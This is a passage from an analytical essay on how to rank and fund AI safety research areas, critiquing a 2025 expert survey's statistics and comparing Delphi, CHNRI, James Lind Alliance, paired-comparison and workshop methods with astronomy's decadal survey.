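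The Singapore Consensus is another example. A funder that split its budget evenly among the three areas in the 2025 version, and then evenly among the parts of each area, would have given societal resilience a ninth of the money. An even split among the four areas in the 2026 version would give it a quarter. Some of that increase comes from relabelling, because the organisers moved research on tracking how people use AI systems and chips from control to resilience. Few funders would divide their money so mechanically, but an official skimming the headings could easily conclude that experts now want to spend more than twice as much on resilience.

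Astro2020's organisers also had to redraw the boundaries between panels. They added a sixth science panel because research on planets around other stars, and astronomy that combines light with gravitational waves and particles, had grown rapidly. The extra panel made room for four more questions. They also split the panel on space telescopes in two because it had so many proposals. The split was less likely to distort the result, since the programme panels were not ranking projects and had no fixed number of places to fill.

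Any way of dividing a field into areas favors some of them, but a convener can check how much the division affects the ranking. It can publish the proposed areas for comment before scoring starts, then recalculate the ranking afterward with some areas merged or split in plausible ways. A funder can be more confident in an area that stays near the top each time.

### Why a telescope is easier to compare

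Astronomers have less trouble with boundaries because a telescope is a definite object. Before Astro2020, NASA paid for studies of four large space missions, including LUVOIR, with a mirror 8 to 15 metres across, and HabEx, with a mirror of 3.2 to 4 metres. The survey committee concluded that LUVOIR would cost $17 billion and might not be ready until the 2050s, while HabEx would fall short of the scientific goals. It recommended a six-metre telescope instead, at an estimated $11 billion, for launch in the first half of the 2040s, SpaceNews reported in November 2021.

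The committee could choose something in between because it had a measurement it could adjust, the size of the mirror. Astronomers can estimate how that size affects the number of planets within reach, and engineers can estimate how it affects the price. Holz gives the target as about 25 planets at a distance from their stars suitable for life.

Interpretability research can't be specified by size, as a telescope with a six-metre mirror can. Researchers disagree about what a complete explanation of a model would look like, so they can't easily say how much closer £10 million would bring them to one. The cost is largely up to the funder, which could get some useful work from two researchers or two hundred, whereas half a telescope is useless. The models also change, so a method that explains today's may not work on those that companies release next year.

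A sponsor can make research areas more comparable by attaching the same sum and deadline to each, as O'Brien and colleagues did with $10 million over two years. It can also ask for proposals with a stated result, such as a tool that finds deliberately planted flaws in a model of a given size. People can estimate the cost of such a proposal fairly well, but the committee then compares particular plans, and the best plan in an area may be a poor guide to the value of other work there.

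Some AI safety spending is like spending on a telescope, for instance on a computing cluster for academics or a secure facility where outsiders can test unreleased models. It would make sense to assess these as projects, separately from open-ended research. Astro2020 did something similar by creating a separate panel for grants, theory, computing and data archives.

There is a danger that the projects that are easiest to compare will also attract the most money. According to the National Academies, the panel on the profession complained that the NSF's astronomy division spent only 17.5% of its budget on its main grants for individual researchers. The largest share had historically gone to running facilities. The success rate for grant applications fell from 50% in 1990 to about 15% in 2015. Many things influence a budget, but a telescope with a price and a launch date is presumably easier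 to defend than a few hundred small grants.

### What falls off the list

Some work is missing because the organisers ruled it out. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus exclude policy research, and O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and social factors. These exclusions make a list easier to compare and, in Singapore's case, easier for rival countries to accept.

But the excluded work may be more valuable than some of what stays on the list. The 2026 contributors thought companies could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods. On child sexual abuse imagery, they judged the science comparatively mature and thought the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. Research on how to do that would often count as policy, so a government that treated a technical list as complete would tend to neglect it.

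Astro2020 had similar limits. Its members studied the astronomy that the Department of Energy supports but could recommend activities only to NASA and the NSF. They also did not rank new projects against three missions from the previous survey that were still in development.

Whether a minority approach gets listed depends heavily on who takes part, particularly when the organisers build a draft from established agendas. An unranked list helps somewhat, because adding an unusual idea doesn't push anything else down. The 2026 Singapore list includes "Scientist AI", Bengio's proposal for a system that would judge the actions of AI agents without being an agent itself. It may well deserve its place, but Bengio was also on the steering committee. A similar idea from a PhD student who wasn't invited would have had a much worse chance of being included.

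A question with no established research community is even worse off, because nobody is there to write the paper, sit on the panel or answer the survey. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had cited as examples of each area, and still had to drop 29 of the 105 areas from their ranking because too few people had rated them. An area with no literature would probably not have made the list, though the survey asked respondents what was missing.

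Astronomy shows how much a dedicated group can help turn long-standing problems in a profession, such as harassment and unequal access, into proposals with cost estimates. All six surveys before Astro2020 discussed the profession, but none had a formal panel for it. Astro2020 created one, which set out seven goals and estimated that the most important measures would cost about $40 million a year, as the National Academies reported. The main report included ten recommendations on the subject, by Holz's count.

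Asking for well-defined questions can exclude useful work. Some astronomers told Astro2020 that the discoveries that transformed their field had mostly come from new instruments, and that nobody had framed the right question beforehand. The discovery areas partly answered this objection. AI safety researchers also find behaviour nobody predicted, so a convener could reserve a few places on the list for exploratory work and for subjects without an existing community. It should also publish the topics it rejected, with a sentence explaining each rejection. This would take very little work, and researchers whose subject was not on the list would know whether anyone had considered it.

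## Scoring research areas by survey

The quickest way to rank a finished list is to ask experts to score each entry. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy between December 2024 and March 2025, and published a ranking with scores to two decimal places. Most of those scores come from a handful of people, so the exact order means little. Some of the broader patterns are much more reliable, and a funder can use them.

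### The questions and who answered them

O'Brien and colleagues took most of their first list of research areas from a 2024 review of open problems in language model safety. They revised it after talking to about 15 experts and tried the survey questions on a small group. The final list had 105 areas in 20 categories, such as robustness, interpretability and multi-agent interactions.

Of the 515 researchers invited to the AI survey, 53 took part, about 10%. Health researchers have scored research ideas in a similar way for years, and usually 30% to 70% of the people they invite respond, according to part VII of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, a review of 50 such exercises. Even at those rates, the reviewers worried that people who replied might differ from people who did not. Among the AI survey participants who described themselves, about half worked in academia,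 and only one worked mainly for a government.

Each respondent chose one or more categories that matched their expertise, then said how far they agreed with two statements about each area in them. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People could also skip an area or say they didn't know. The statements were, in substance:

- Importance: resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means the loss of more than 100 lives or an economic impact above $10 billion.
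- Tractability: an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress on the area's challenges.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get what they call the promise score, which can range from 1 to 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both statements.

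The 53 respondents completed 546 assessments across 105 research areas. O'Brien and colleagues report a mean of 5.2 as if it were the number of areas each person assessed, but it is the mean number of assessments per area. Each respondent assessed about ten areas on average. Confidence in a particular area's score should therefore reflect about five raters rather than all 53 respondents.

### The leading results

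These were the ten highest promise scores, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Place | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
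| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing models' hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring how groups of agents behave | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
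| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

Six of the ten are about evaluating dangerous capabilities. All six multi-agent areas finished in the top 18. Several topics in the mathematical theory of deep learning finished at the bottom, the lowest with a score of 4.67.

The top two and bottom three areas each had only three or four raters. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because the average of a few answers varies more than the average of many. Areas with at least ten raters on both questions all scored between 8.04 and 18.59. Deep learning theory may well deserve its low rank, since it is a long way from preventing a disaster, but three raters are too few to establish that.

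### How much one answer matters

The winning score is 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. Only three people rated that area's importance, so all three must have answered 5. If one of them had answered 4, the average would have been 4.67 and the score 19.83, putting the area third. An answer of 3 would have lowered the average to 4.33 and the score to 18.42, putting it sixth.

A single rater can also move an area up the ranking. Control mechanisms for untrusted models came 15th with a score of 17.00 from four raters. If one of them had rated its importance a point higher, the area would have scored 18.06 and tied for ninth. By contrast, if one of the 16 people who rated hidden capabilities had rated its importance a point lower, its score would have fallen by only 0.27, moving it from sixth to seventh.

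Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, used a standard formula to work out how many reviewers a grant application needs. If σ is the standard deviation of the reviewers' scores and L is the acceptable error in their average, the number needed for 95% confidence is (1.96 × σ / L)². On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, four reviewers are enough to estimate the average to within one point, but estimating it to within a tenth of a point would take 384.

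They based that standard deviation on students scoring proposals for short films, so it is only a rough guide to how much experts' ratings vary. But it falls within the range O'Brien and colleagues found. Their raters' standard deviation on importance was about 0.7 for agent monitoring and about 1.6 for building verifiable AI architectures. In their published top 15, average importance ranges from 4 to 5, so four raters can't reliably distinguish the most important of those areas from the least.

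A study of real grant applications supports a less demanding standard. *Menage a Quoi?* (Snell 2015) simulated review panels of different sizes using 100 fellowship applications to Canada's main health research funder, each with nine independent scores. Luck played a large part in panels of three or fewer reviewers. Five was a practical number because adding more improved consistency only slightly. In the AI ranking, 34 of the 76 areas had fewer than five raters on at least one question, including eight of the top 15 and four of the top five.

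If O'Brien and colleagues had required at least five ratings on both questions, agent monitoring would have ranked first and hidden capabilities second, followed by three multi-agent areas. The tests for weapons knowledge, deception and hacking would have dropped out of the ranking because they had too few ratings, even though their scores would not have changed.

Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in part VI of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, tested how many scorers are needed for stable results, using 91 experts who had scored 205 ideas for research on newborn health. They drew random samples from the group and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full group's. Samples of 15 people typically matched 12 of the 20. Samples of 55 matched 15, and larger ones did little better. They concluded that 45 to 55 scorers were enough for fairly stable results. The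 AI safety survey's total of 53 respondents falls within that range, but they saw only the categories they had chosen, whereas the newborn health experts saw the whole list and left blanks only where they felt uninformed.

Even hidden capabilities, the area with the most raters, has an uncertain rank. O'Brien and colleagues published the variance of its 16 answers, which was the lowest combined variance they reported. If the two averages are independent, these figures give a 95% interval of roughly 17.0 to 20.2 for its promise score. Hidden capabilities could then rank anywhere from about 3rd to about 16th if every other area kept its published score. The real uncertainty is greater, because the other scores are uncertain too.

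### What multiplying the averages assumes

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the averages because they thought a priority area should score well on both. This makes sense for a funder, who gains little from research that solves an unimportant problem or fails to solve an important one. A ranking of dangers alone would not help a funder much in choosing what to support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi survey of 272 experts, covers how severe various risks are but not what could be done about them at a given cost.

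A common and correct objection to multiplying the survey answers is that they are not really quantities. Safety engineers do the same with ratings of how severe, likely and detectable a failure is, and *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* criticises this because such scales only put answers in order. A 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high, and the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. The starting number is also arbitrary. O'Brien and colleagues could have numbered the answers from 0 to 4, which would have changed every product, but renumbering them this way leaves the top ten in the same order. These problems with the scale matter much less here than the number of raters.

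Multiplying averages also loses information about who gave which answers. Suppose two experts rate an area. One gives it 5 for both importance and tractability, and the other gives it 1 for both. Both averages are 3, so the promise score is 9. A different area also scores 9 if one expert thinks it vital but hopeless (5 and 1) and the other thinks it unimportant but easy (1 and 5). But an expert considers the area an excellent investment only in the first case. O'Brien and colleagues could have told these cases apart by multiplying each person's two answers before averaging.

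The bigger problem is that experts rate how strongly they agree with a statement, not how large the benefit would be. An expert who is certain that an area would help prevent accidents killing 200 people could answer 5. Another who thinks a different area might well prevent a catastrophe killing millions, but isn't sure, could answer 4. The funder might reasonably prefer the second area. Likewise, a tractability score of 4 suggests that $10 million would probably bring noticeable progress, but that could mean solving 5% of the problem or half of it. The promise score therefore can't serve as an estimate of harm prevented per dollar or as a formula for dividing a budget.

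### The limits of $10 million and two years

The fixed sum and deadline count against slow or expensive research. O'Brien and colleagues listed nine areas where importance most exceeded tractability, shown here with their places in the full ranking.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
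| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing, which shields a model while it runs | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
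| Eliciting knowledge that a model has but does not state | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

Access control received the same average importance rating as testing for deception, which ranked third overall. It ranked 44th because its raters thought it was less tractable. With an equal tractability rating, it would have tied for third. The budget specified in the survey question can therefore affect an area's rank as much as the research itself does.

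O'Brien and colleagues describe most of these areas as not tractable at this scale, which is a little too strong. Only two of the nine averaged below 3, the neutral answer. The experts were mostly unsure whether $10 million would achieve much.

They also recommend larger programmes for several of these areas, lasting two to five years and costing more than $10 million each. They may well be right. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, about a separate exercise in 2026, also describes many of the most important security priorities as among the hardest to carry out. But O'Brien and colleagues never asked the experts what $50 million or $100 million would do. A rater might give a low score because the work needs expensive hardware, because it needs ten years whatever the budget, or because companies would not adopt the results. More money solves only the first problem. A funder considering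 a large programme should ask the experts about two or three specific budgets.

The $10 million was also for a single area. At that price, funding the published top 15 would cost $150 million, and AI Forge's reported $40 million would cover four. If a government split £10 million among ten leading areas, it would be relying on tractability ratings given for a sum several times larger than it was spending on any one area.

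### When experts rate their own fields

Specialists know best what two more years and $10 million would achieve in their field, but they also tend to be biased towards it, because they chose a field they consider important and need funding for it. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that if everyone rated their own field, this bias would be about the same for every field. It would then do little harm, since adding half a point to every score barely changes the order, but if the bias varied, the field with the most enthusiastic specialists would have an advantage.

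Respondents do not seem to have simply promoted their own subjects. People who chose the category on deep learning theory gave its four areas average importance scores of only 2.00 to 2.67. Those who chose the category on theoretical foundations and provable safety gave several of its areas low marks for tractability. But 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders. It seems weak, because people who had assessed about ten areas in their own fields would probably find at least one worth funding.

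Self-selection also makes the scores hard to compare, even if everyone is honest. Suppose the people who rated hacking tests tick 5 whenever they are fairly convinced, while those who rated agent monitoring save 5 for near certainty. Agent monitoring could then score lower even though both groups think equally well of their subjects. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) explains how to correct for this. It treats each score as the sum of the item's true value, the rater's leniency or strictness, and random error. If two people have rated some of the same items, the differences between their scores show who is stricter, and a chain of such overlaps can extend the comparison to a whole panel.

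MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 raters scoring 3,000 items on a 100-point scale. With two raters per item, simple averages were wrong by about 10 points. Correcting for strictness reduced the error to about 6 points with two or three raters per item, while simple averaging needed more than six raters to do as well. The benefit depends on how much raters differ, and the simulation assumed large differences. The method also fails if the panel splits into groups that rated no items in common. Many respondents to the AI safety survey probably did rate some of the same items, since they could choose several categories. But O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the individual ratings, so readers can't check the overlap or make the correction.

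The survey left 29 areas unranked for lack of raters, including all 24 areas in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models. A funder cannot judge the value of the unranked areas from their absence. The remaining five areas included testing whether AI can automate AI research, which some funders would consider urgent.

### Errors in the published ranking

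Two areas in O'Brien and colleagues' top 15 averaged below 4 for tractability, although they state that every area on the list averaged at least 4 on both questions. Safety and emergent behaviour in multi-agent interactions, in 11th place, scored 3.86, and research on how language models reason, in 12th, scored 3.50. In the full results, 15 areas meet the condition, in places 1 to 10, 13 to 16, and 19. They appear to have printed the first 15 rows of the full ranking instead of the 15 areas that met the condition.

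Their table omits transparency and communication between agents, which ranked 16th, and designing AI to accommodate several value systems, which ranked 19th. The correction doesn't change the general picture much, and three multi-agent areas appear either way. But the correction matters to anyone using the table to decide what to fund.

A mismatch between the results and the recommendations could waste more money. O'Brien and colleagues advise funders to support "scalable oversight tools" in the short term, citing high promise and strong consensus. But in the category they call scalable oversight and alignment techniques, the highest-ranked area, debate between AI systems, came 32nd. The other four came 43rd, 47th, 63rd and 69th. They may have meant agent monitoring, which came fourth but belongs to another category. An official who read only the summary could fund the wrong research and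 believe that experts had recommended it.

### The case for using it as directional evidence

O'Brien and colleagues say that the ranking should be read as "directional" rather than precise, and treated as one piece of evidence among many. They acknowledge the small sample, uneven coverage, possible bias towards respondents' own work and the disadvantage to long-term research. They also note that new problems had appeared by publication, and that respondents had suggested 16 research directions missing from the list.

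Supporters of the survey argue for using it despite its limitations because funders have to choose between research areas anyway. Without a comparison, money tends to go to the best-known laboratories and the most popular approaches. Even a rough survey can draw attention to something a funder had overlooked.

The pattern they emphasise most, a preference for practical evaluation over theory, is also among the best supported. The category on the science of evaluation has five areas, each with 14 to 16 raters, and the one on theoretical foundations and provable safety has six, each with 10 to 12. Every evaluation area scored higher than every theory area. The lowest evaluation score was 15.45 and the highest theory score was 13.06. One respondent's answers could have closed the gap between those two areas, but not reversed the overall pattern. Stricter raters in the theory areas might explain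 part of the gap between the categories, and so might the two-year limit. Still, a funder planning to spend most of a two-year budget on theory should have a good reason for doing so despite these results.

The spread of answers is also useful, because it shows disagreement that an average hides. The 12 raters gave building verifiable AI architectures an average importance of 3.92, but the variance was 2.63, so some must have rated it very highly and others very low. A funder willing to take risks might find such an area more interesting than one that every rater scored 4.

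### What a sounder repeat would need

The organisers should set a minimum number of ratings per area before the survey opens. Five is defensible, and ten would be better. Ten ratings for each of 105 areas would mean 1,050 assessments, almost twice as many as O'Brien and colleagues collected. At about ten areas per person, that would take just over 100 respondents if they spread their ratings evenly across the list, and over 1,000 invitations at a 10% response rate. A sponsor could pay respondents, which O'Brien and colleagues are considering, or shorten the list. Areas that miss the minimum should appear in the main table as unrated, so that nobody mistakes them for low priorities.

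Each place in the ranking also needs an interval. Organisers often calculate intervals by bootstrapping, drawing random samples of the raters, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the results each time. Song, Adeloye and colleagues (2024) did this with 42 experts and 163 ideas in *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*. Their top idea scored 0.860, with an interval from 0.805 to 0.900. The seventh scored 0.808, with an interval from 0.750 to 0.856, so the two intervals overlap considerably. Ranks can be just as uncertain. In an example from *csranks* (2024), which describes software for calculating intervals for ranks, the United Kingdom's true place in an international comparison of mathematics scores could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd.

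Bootstrapping would not have helped with the top AI area, though. All three importance ratings were 5, so every sample would also average 5.00, and the interval would suggest certainty. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model that avoids this problem. The model estimates from all the scores how much proposals and raters usually vary, then pulls extreme averages towards the middle, especially when few people gave them. Suppose areas average 3.8 for importance, their true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Three ratings of 5 would then give an estimate of about 4.3, while 16 would give about 4.8.

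Heyard and colleagues use the model to calculate each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of each rival's probability of being better. If one rival has a 40% chance of being better, another has 30% and the rest have none, the expected rank is 1.7. They fund proposals clearly above the line set by the budget, reject those clearly below it, and propose a lottery for those whose intervals overlap it. They use 50% intervals, which they describe as a political choice to keep the lottery group small.

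A survey of research areas could use the same approach to sort them into leading, middle and low tiers, and the report would list the areas in each tier alphabetically. Within a tier, the funder could choose according to cost, the quality of the applicants and how much others already spend on the area. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) included others' spending in its measure of cost-effectiveness. Some areas will only just miss a higher tier, so the organisers should mark any area whose interval crosses a boundary.

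Finally, people from outside each area should rate it too. In the newborn health exercise, Yoshida and colleagues found that researchers and non-researchers agreed on only ten of their top 20 ideas. Scorers in poorer countries also gave higher marks than those in richer ones, particularly for impact and equity. Some of the disagreement about the top 20 would arise by chance, but organisers should still check whether the choice of raters affects the outcome.

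In AI safety, each respondent could rate areas in their own field and then five more, chosen at random from the rest of the list. This would create the overlaps that MacKay and colleagues need to correct for differences in respondents' strictness. Respondents from outside a field will know less about it, particularly about what $10 million could achieve, and may repeat fashionable opinions. The organisers should publish insiders' and outsiders' averages side by side. If interpretability researchers give an area in their field 4.8 for importance and everyone else gives it 3.1, the funder should ask both groups why before paying for it.

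## Workshops, repeated rounds and the reliability of expert rankings

A survey can show that interpretability researchers rate their field more highly than everyone else does, but it doesn't let either group find out why. One group may know of an experiment the other missed, or the two may have read the question differently. Some other ways of ranking research let experts respond to each other. Others split the judgement into separate criteria or involve the people the research is meant to help. Health researchers have the most experience with these methods.

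### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, the American policy research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of a group discussion without bringing the experts together. In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The experts answered five questionnaires. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest at first, but about twice the lowest by the end.

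A Delphi exercise to rank research usually works like this:

1. The convener recruits a panel and gives it a list of research areas, or asks the panel to suggest some.
2. Each expert scores the areas privately and gives reasons.
3. The convener sends everyone the median score for each area, the spread of scores and the reasons, without names.
4. The experts score again. The convener asks anyone far from the middle to explain.
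5. The rounds continue until the scores settle or the panel meets a threshold for consensus, often 75% agreement.

The Delphi method suits a field where experts are far apart or reluctant to contradict someone senior. A PhD student can tell a Turing Award winner that an idea has already failed, and the winner has to consider the argument without knowing who made it.

The weakness of repeated rounds is that scores can converge for bad reasons. Some experts move towards the median because they are tired of defending themselves, and others drop out. Suppose 14 of 20 experts favour an area and six oppose it. If four of the opponents skip the next round, support rises from 70% to 88% and passes the threshold for consensus, although nobody has changed their mind. A convener should therefore report how many experts left and what they had said before leaving. Experts can also converge on a wrong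 answer.

### Scoring on several criteria

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed its method in the 2000s, under the epidemiologist Igor Rudan and others. Experts propose research ideas, then score each one against several criteria, usually five: whether researchers could answer the question, whether the result would lead to an effective intervention, whether anyone could deliver that intervention, how much disease it could prevent and whether it would make health more equal.

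Experts answer yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), and leave a blank where they don't know enough. An idea's score on one criterion, C, is the average of the answers received. The overall research priority score is a weighted average:

Research priority score = (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + w₅C₅) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅)

In the full version of the method, technical experts judge what research could achieve, and a wider group that can include parents, health workers and officials sets the weights (w) according to which achievements they think matter most. The method also measures agreement by taking the share of scorers who gave the most common answer to each question and averaging it over all the questions.

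The weights given to the criteria can change which project ranks first. Suppose one AI safety project scores 90, 60, 80, 50 and 40 on the five criteria, and another scores 50, 80, 40, 95 and 40, where the fourth score is for reduction of harm. With equal weights, the first project wins by 64 to 61. If the wider group gives reduction of harm double weight, the second wins by about 67 to 62. Anyone running such an exercise should fix the weights before seeing the scores.

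CHNRI suits long lists of specific ideas, because hundreds of people can score them by email. It also shows where each idea is weak. But adding up the scores lets high marks on some criteria offset a fatal flaw on another. A project that everyone considers impossible could score 0 for answerability, 100 for everything else and 80 overall. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2025 survey multiplied its two averages, which penalises such imbalances more heavily. A convener who prefers CHNRI could require a minimum score on each criterion.

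### Patients, carers and clinicians

The James Lind Alliance, founded in Britain in 2004, runs partnerships in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition or an area of care. The process usually takes more than a year.

1. A steering group drawn from all three groups sets the scope and publishes an open survey asking what people want research to answer.
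2. An information specialist combines similar responses into clear questions and checks the research literature, removing any that good evidence already answers.
3. A second survey cuts the list to perhaps 25 questions.
4. At a final workshop, participants rank the questions in small mixed groups. The facilitators combine the rankings, reshuffle the groups and repeat the exercise, and the whole room then settles the top ten.

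Researchers who aren't also clinicians can't vote, and neither can drug companies, which makes a considerable difference to the priorities. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, compared the treatments prioritised by 14 partnerships with those tested in registered clinical trials. Drugs made up 18% of the partnerships' priorities, 37% of the treatments in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial ones. Patients more often wanted to know about treatments such as physiotherapy, education and psychological support.

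AI safety has no exact equivalent of a patient, but hospitals that use AI agents, people who have lost money to AI-enabled fraud and staff who investigate incidents all know about failures that researchers may not. The method would work well for harms they have already experienced. It would be much worse at ranking research on dangers that nobody has experienced, such as a model hiding its abilities from its developers. Participants would have to rely on specialists to explain why these dangers matter. A top ten list also doesn't show how much the research would cost, and a partnership's questions can be so broad that almost any study would address one of them.

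### Choosing between pairs

In a paired comparison, an expert sees two research areas and picks the one that should be funded first. The standard statistical model for turning many such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each area a strength s. Under the model, experts choose A over B with probability s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)). If interpretability had a strength of 3 and sandboxing 1, experts would choose interpretability 75% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea.

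In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) tested a language model's judgement of research by having it choose between two papers at a time from a set of 38 on reinforcement learning. They turned its choices into an Elo ranking and compared that with how quickly the papers had gained citations.

Choosing between pairs removes the problem of strict and lenient scorers, since someone who never gives more than 3 out of 5 still has to choose. The method suits short lists of similar things. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten areas to 5,460 for the 105 areas in the 2025 survey, although software can skip the least informative comparisons. The method also measures only relative strength, so a funder would need to ask a separate question to find out whether the top-ranked area is a good idea.

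### Talking it through

Unlike a formula, a panel can notice when its five favourite projects all depend on the same untested assumption, and it can correct misunderstandings as they arise. This makes deliberation a good way to build a balanced programme from a shortlist.

People usually worry that confident or senior members will dominate a panel, but discussion can also create agreement that other panels don't share. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had several mock review panels for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) discuss the same grant applications. *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (2017) reports that discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. A funder with one panel would have seen only the growing agreement. Even a decadal survey can't detect this problem, since each of its panels considers different material. A sponsor that can afford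 it should have two panels independently rank at least part of the list.

### The RAND and Irregular agenda

The AI security agenda that RAND, Irregular and others published in July 2026 combined several of these methods. The organisers invited 30 senior experts to scoping interviews, and five took part. They drew up a list of 60 possible projects from those interviews.

Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects, and the researchers merged duplicates. The participants scored each project's importance privately before discussing their reasons in small groups, so the workshop had the independent scoring of a Delphi but not its repeated rounds. Afterwards, seven other experts scored how much effort each project would take, and researchers searched public sources for existing work on it. *AI Security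 Priorities* gives the resulting formula:

Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Effort" covers difficulty and coordination as well as money. The organisers published one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness.

| Place | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | Hub for AI security resources |
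| 2 | Sharing information and incident reports | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Incident response playbooks |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for AI agents |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | Threat models of AI attacking its own host systems |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information and incident reports |
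| 7 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | AI security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | Analysis of how AI capabilities could affect society |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Standard taxonomy |
| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

Information sharing and the risk management framework for agents appear on both lists, partly because the organisers edited the lists. They created the information-sharing entry by merging three projects, two from the importance list and one from the cost-effectiveness list. They filled the resulting gap in the importance list with the agent framework, which had ranked 11th.

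In the original scores, auditing protocols were the only project in both top tens, ranking eighth for importance and second for cost-effectiveness. The published cost-effectiveness list leaves them out, so an official looking for a project that is both important and cost-effective would miss the best candidate unless they read the appendix. The appendix, however, wrongly lists the agent framework as a second project that originally made both top tens.

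The lists have little in common mainly because effort varied so much more than importance. Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varied by a factor of about five and cost-effectiveness by a factor of about 100. The resource hub ranked first for cost-effectiveness even though it had the lowest importance score of the 20. The second list is therefore best read as a list of useful projects that are fairly easy to start. The score also depends on the number of existing efforts, and researchers could only count public work. If they find one existing project where they had counted none, the score halves.

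The importance scores are also fragile because the organisers converted the answers from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording in the scoring guide. Unlike a plain average, this lets experts express that one project is ten times as valuable as another, but it gives enormous influence to anyone who answers 5. The deterrence strategy came first with an average of 46.89. With at most 14 scorers, that average is possible only if nine people scored it and four of them gave it a 5. If one of the four had answered 4, it would have dropped to seventh. On the original scale its average was 4.0, below the 4.4 for confidential computing, which ranked fourth.

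#### Commercial interests

Irregular sells red-teaming, evaluations and audits to AI companies and governments. Its staff helped design the interviews and workshop and wrote parts of the report. Two of its co-founders, who own equity in the company, are among the authors. According to the disclosure statement, several recommendations, including those on red-teaming specifications, auditing and standards, could expand Irregular's market. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring agents and could benefit from the recommendations on agents.

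RAND responded by sending the report to reviewers with no financial interest in the organisations affected. The reviewers read the disclosure first, and RAND asked them whether the method could have systematically favoured the authors' businesses and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

This is more than most exercises in the field have done, and a company trying to promote its own services would be unlikely to leave out an entry for auditing. But the reviewers came in after the researchers had merged the workshop's suggestions, and projects can be dropped or described more favourably at that stage. The disclosure also covers only the authors. The workshop was confidential, so readers know that half the scorers came from industry but not whether any of them worked for Irregular's customers. The organisers could have protected the scorers' privacy and still published a count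 of those with a commercial interest in each project.

### Do experts agree with each other?

All the methods described so far assume that expert judgements have something in common that averaging or discussion can bring out. The best evidence on whether this is true comes from grant review, because funders can give the same proposal to different reviewers.

For *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon sent new reviewers 150 proposals, half of which the NSF had funded and half of which it had rejected. The new reviewers would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, whereas tossing a coin would have reversed half.

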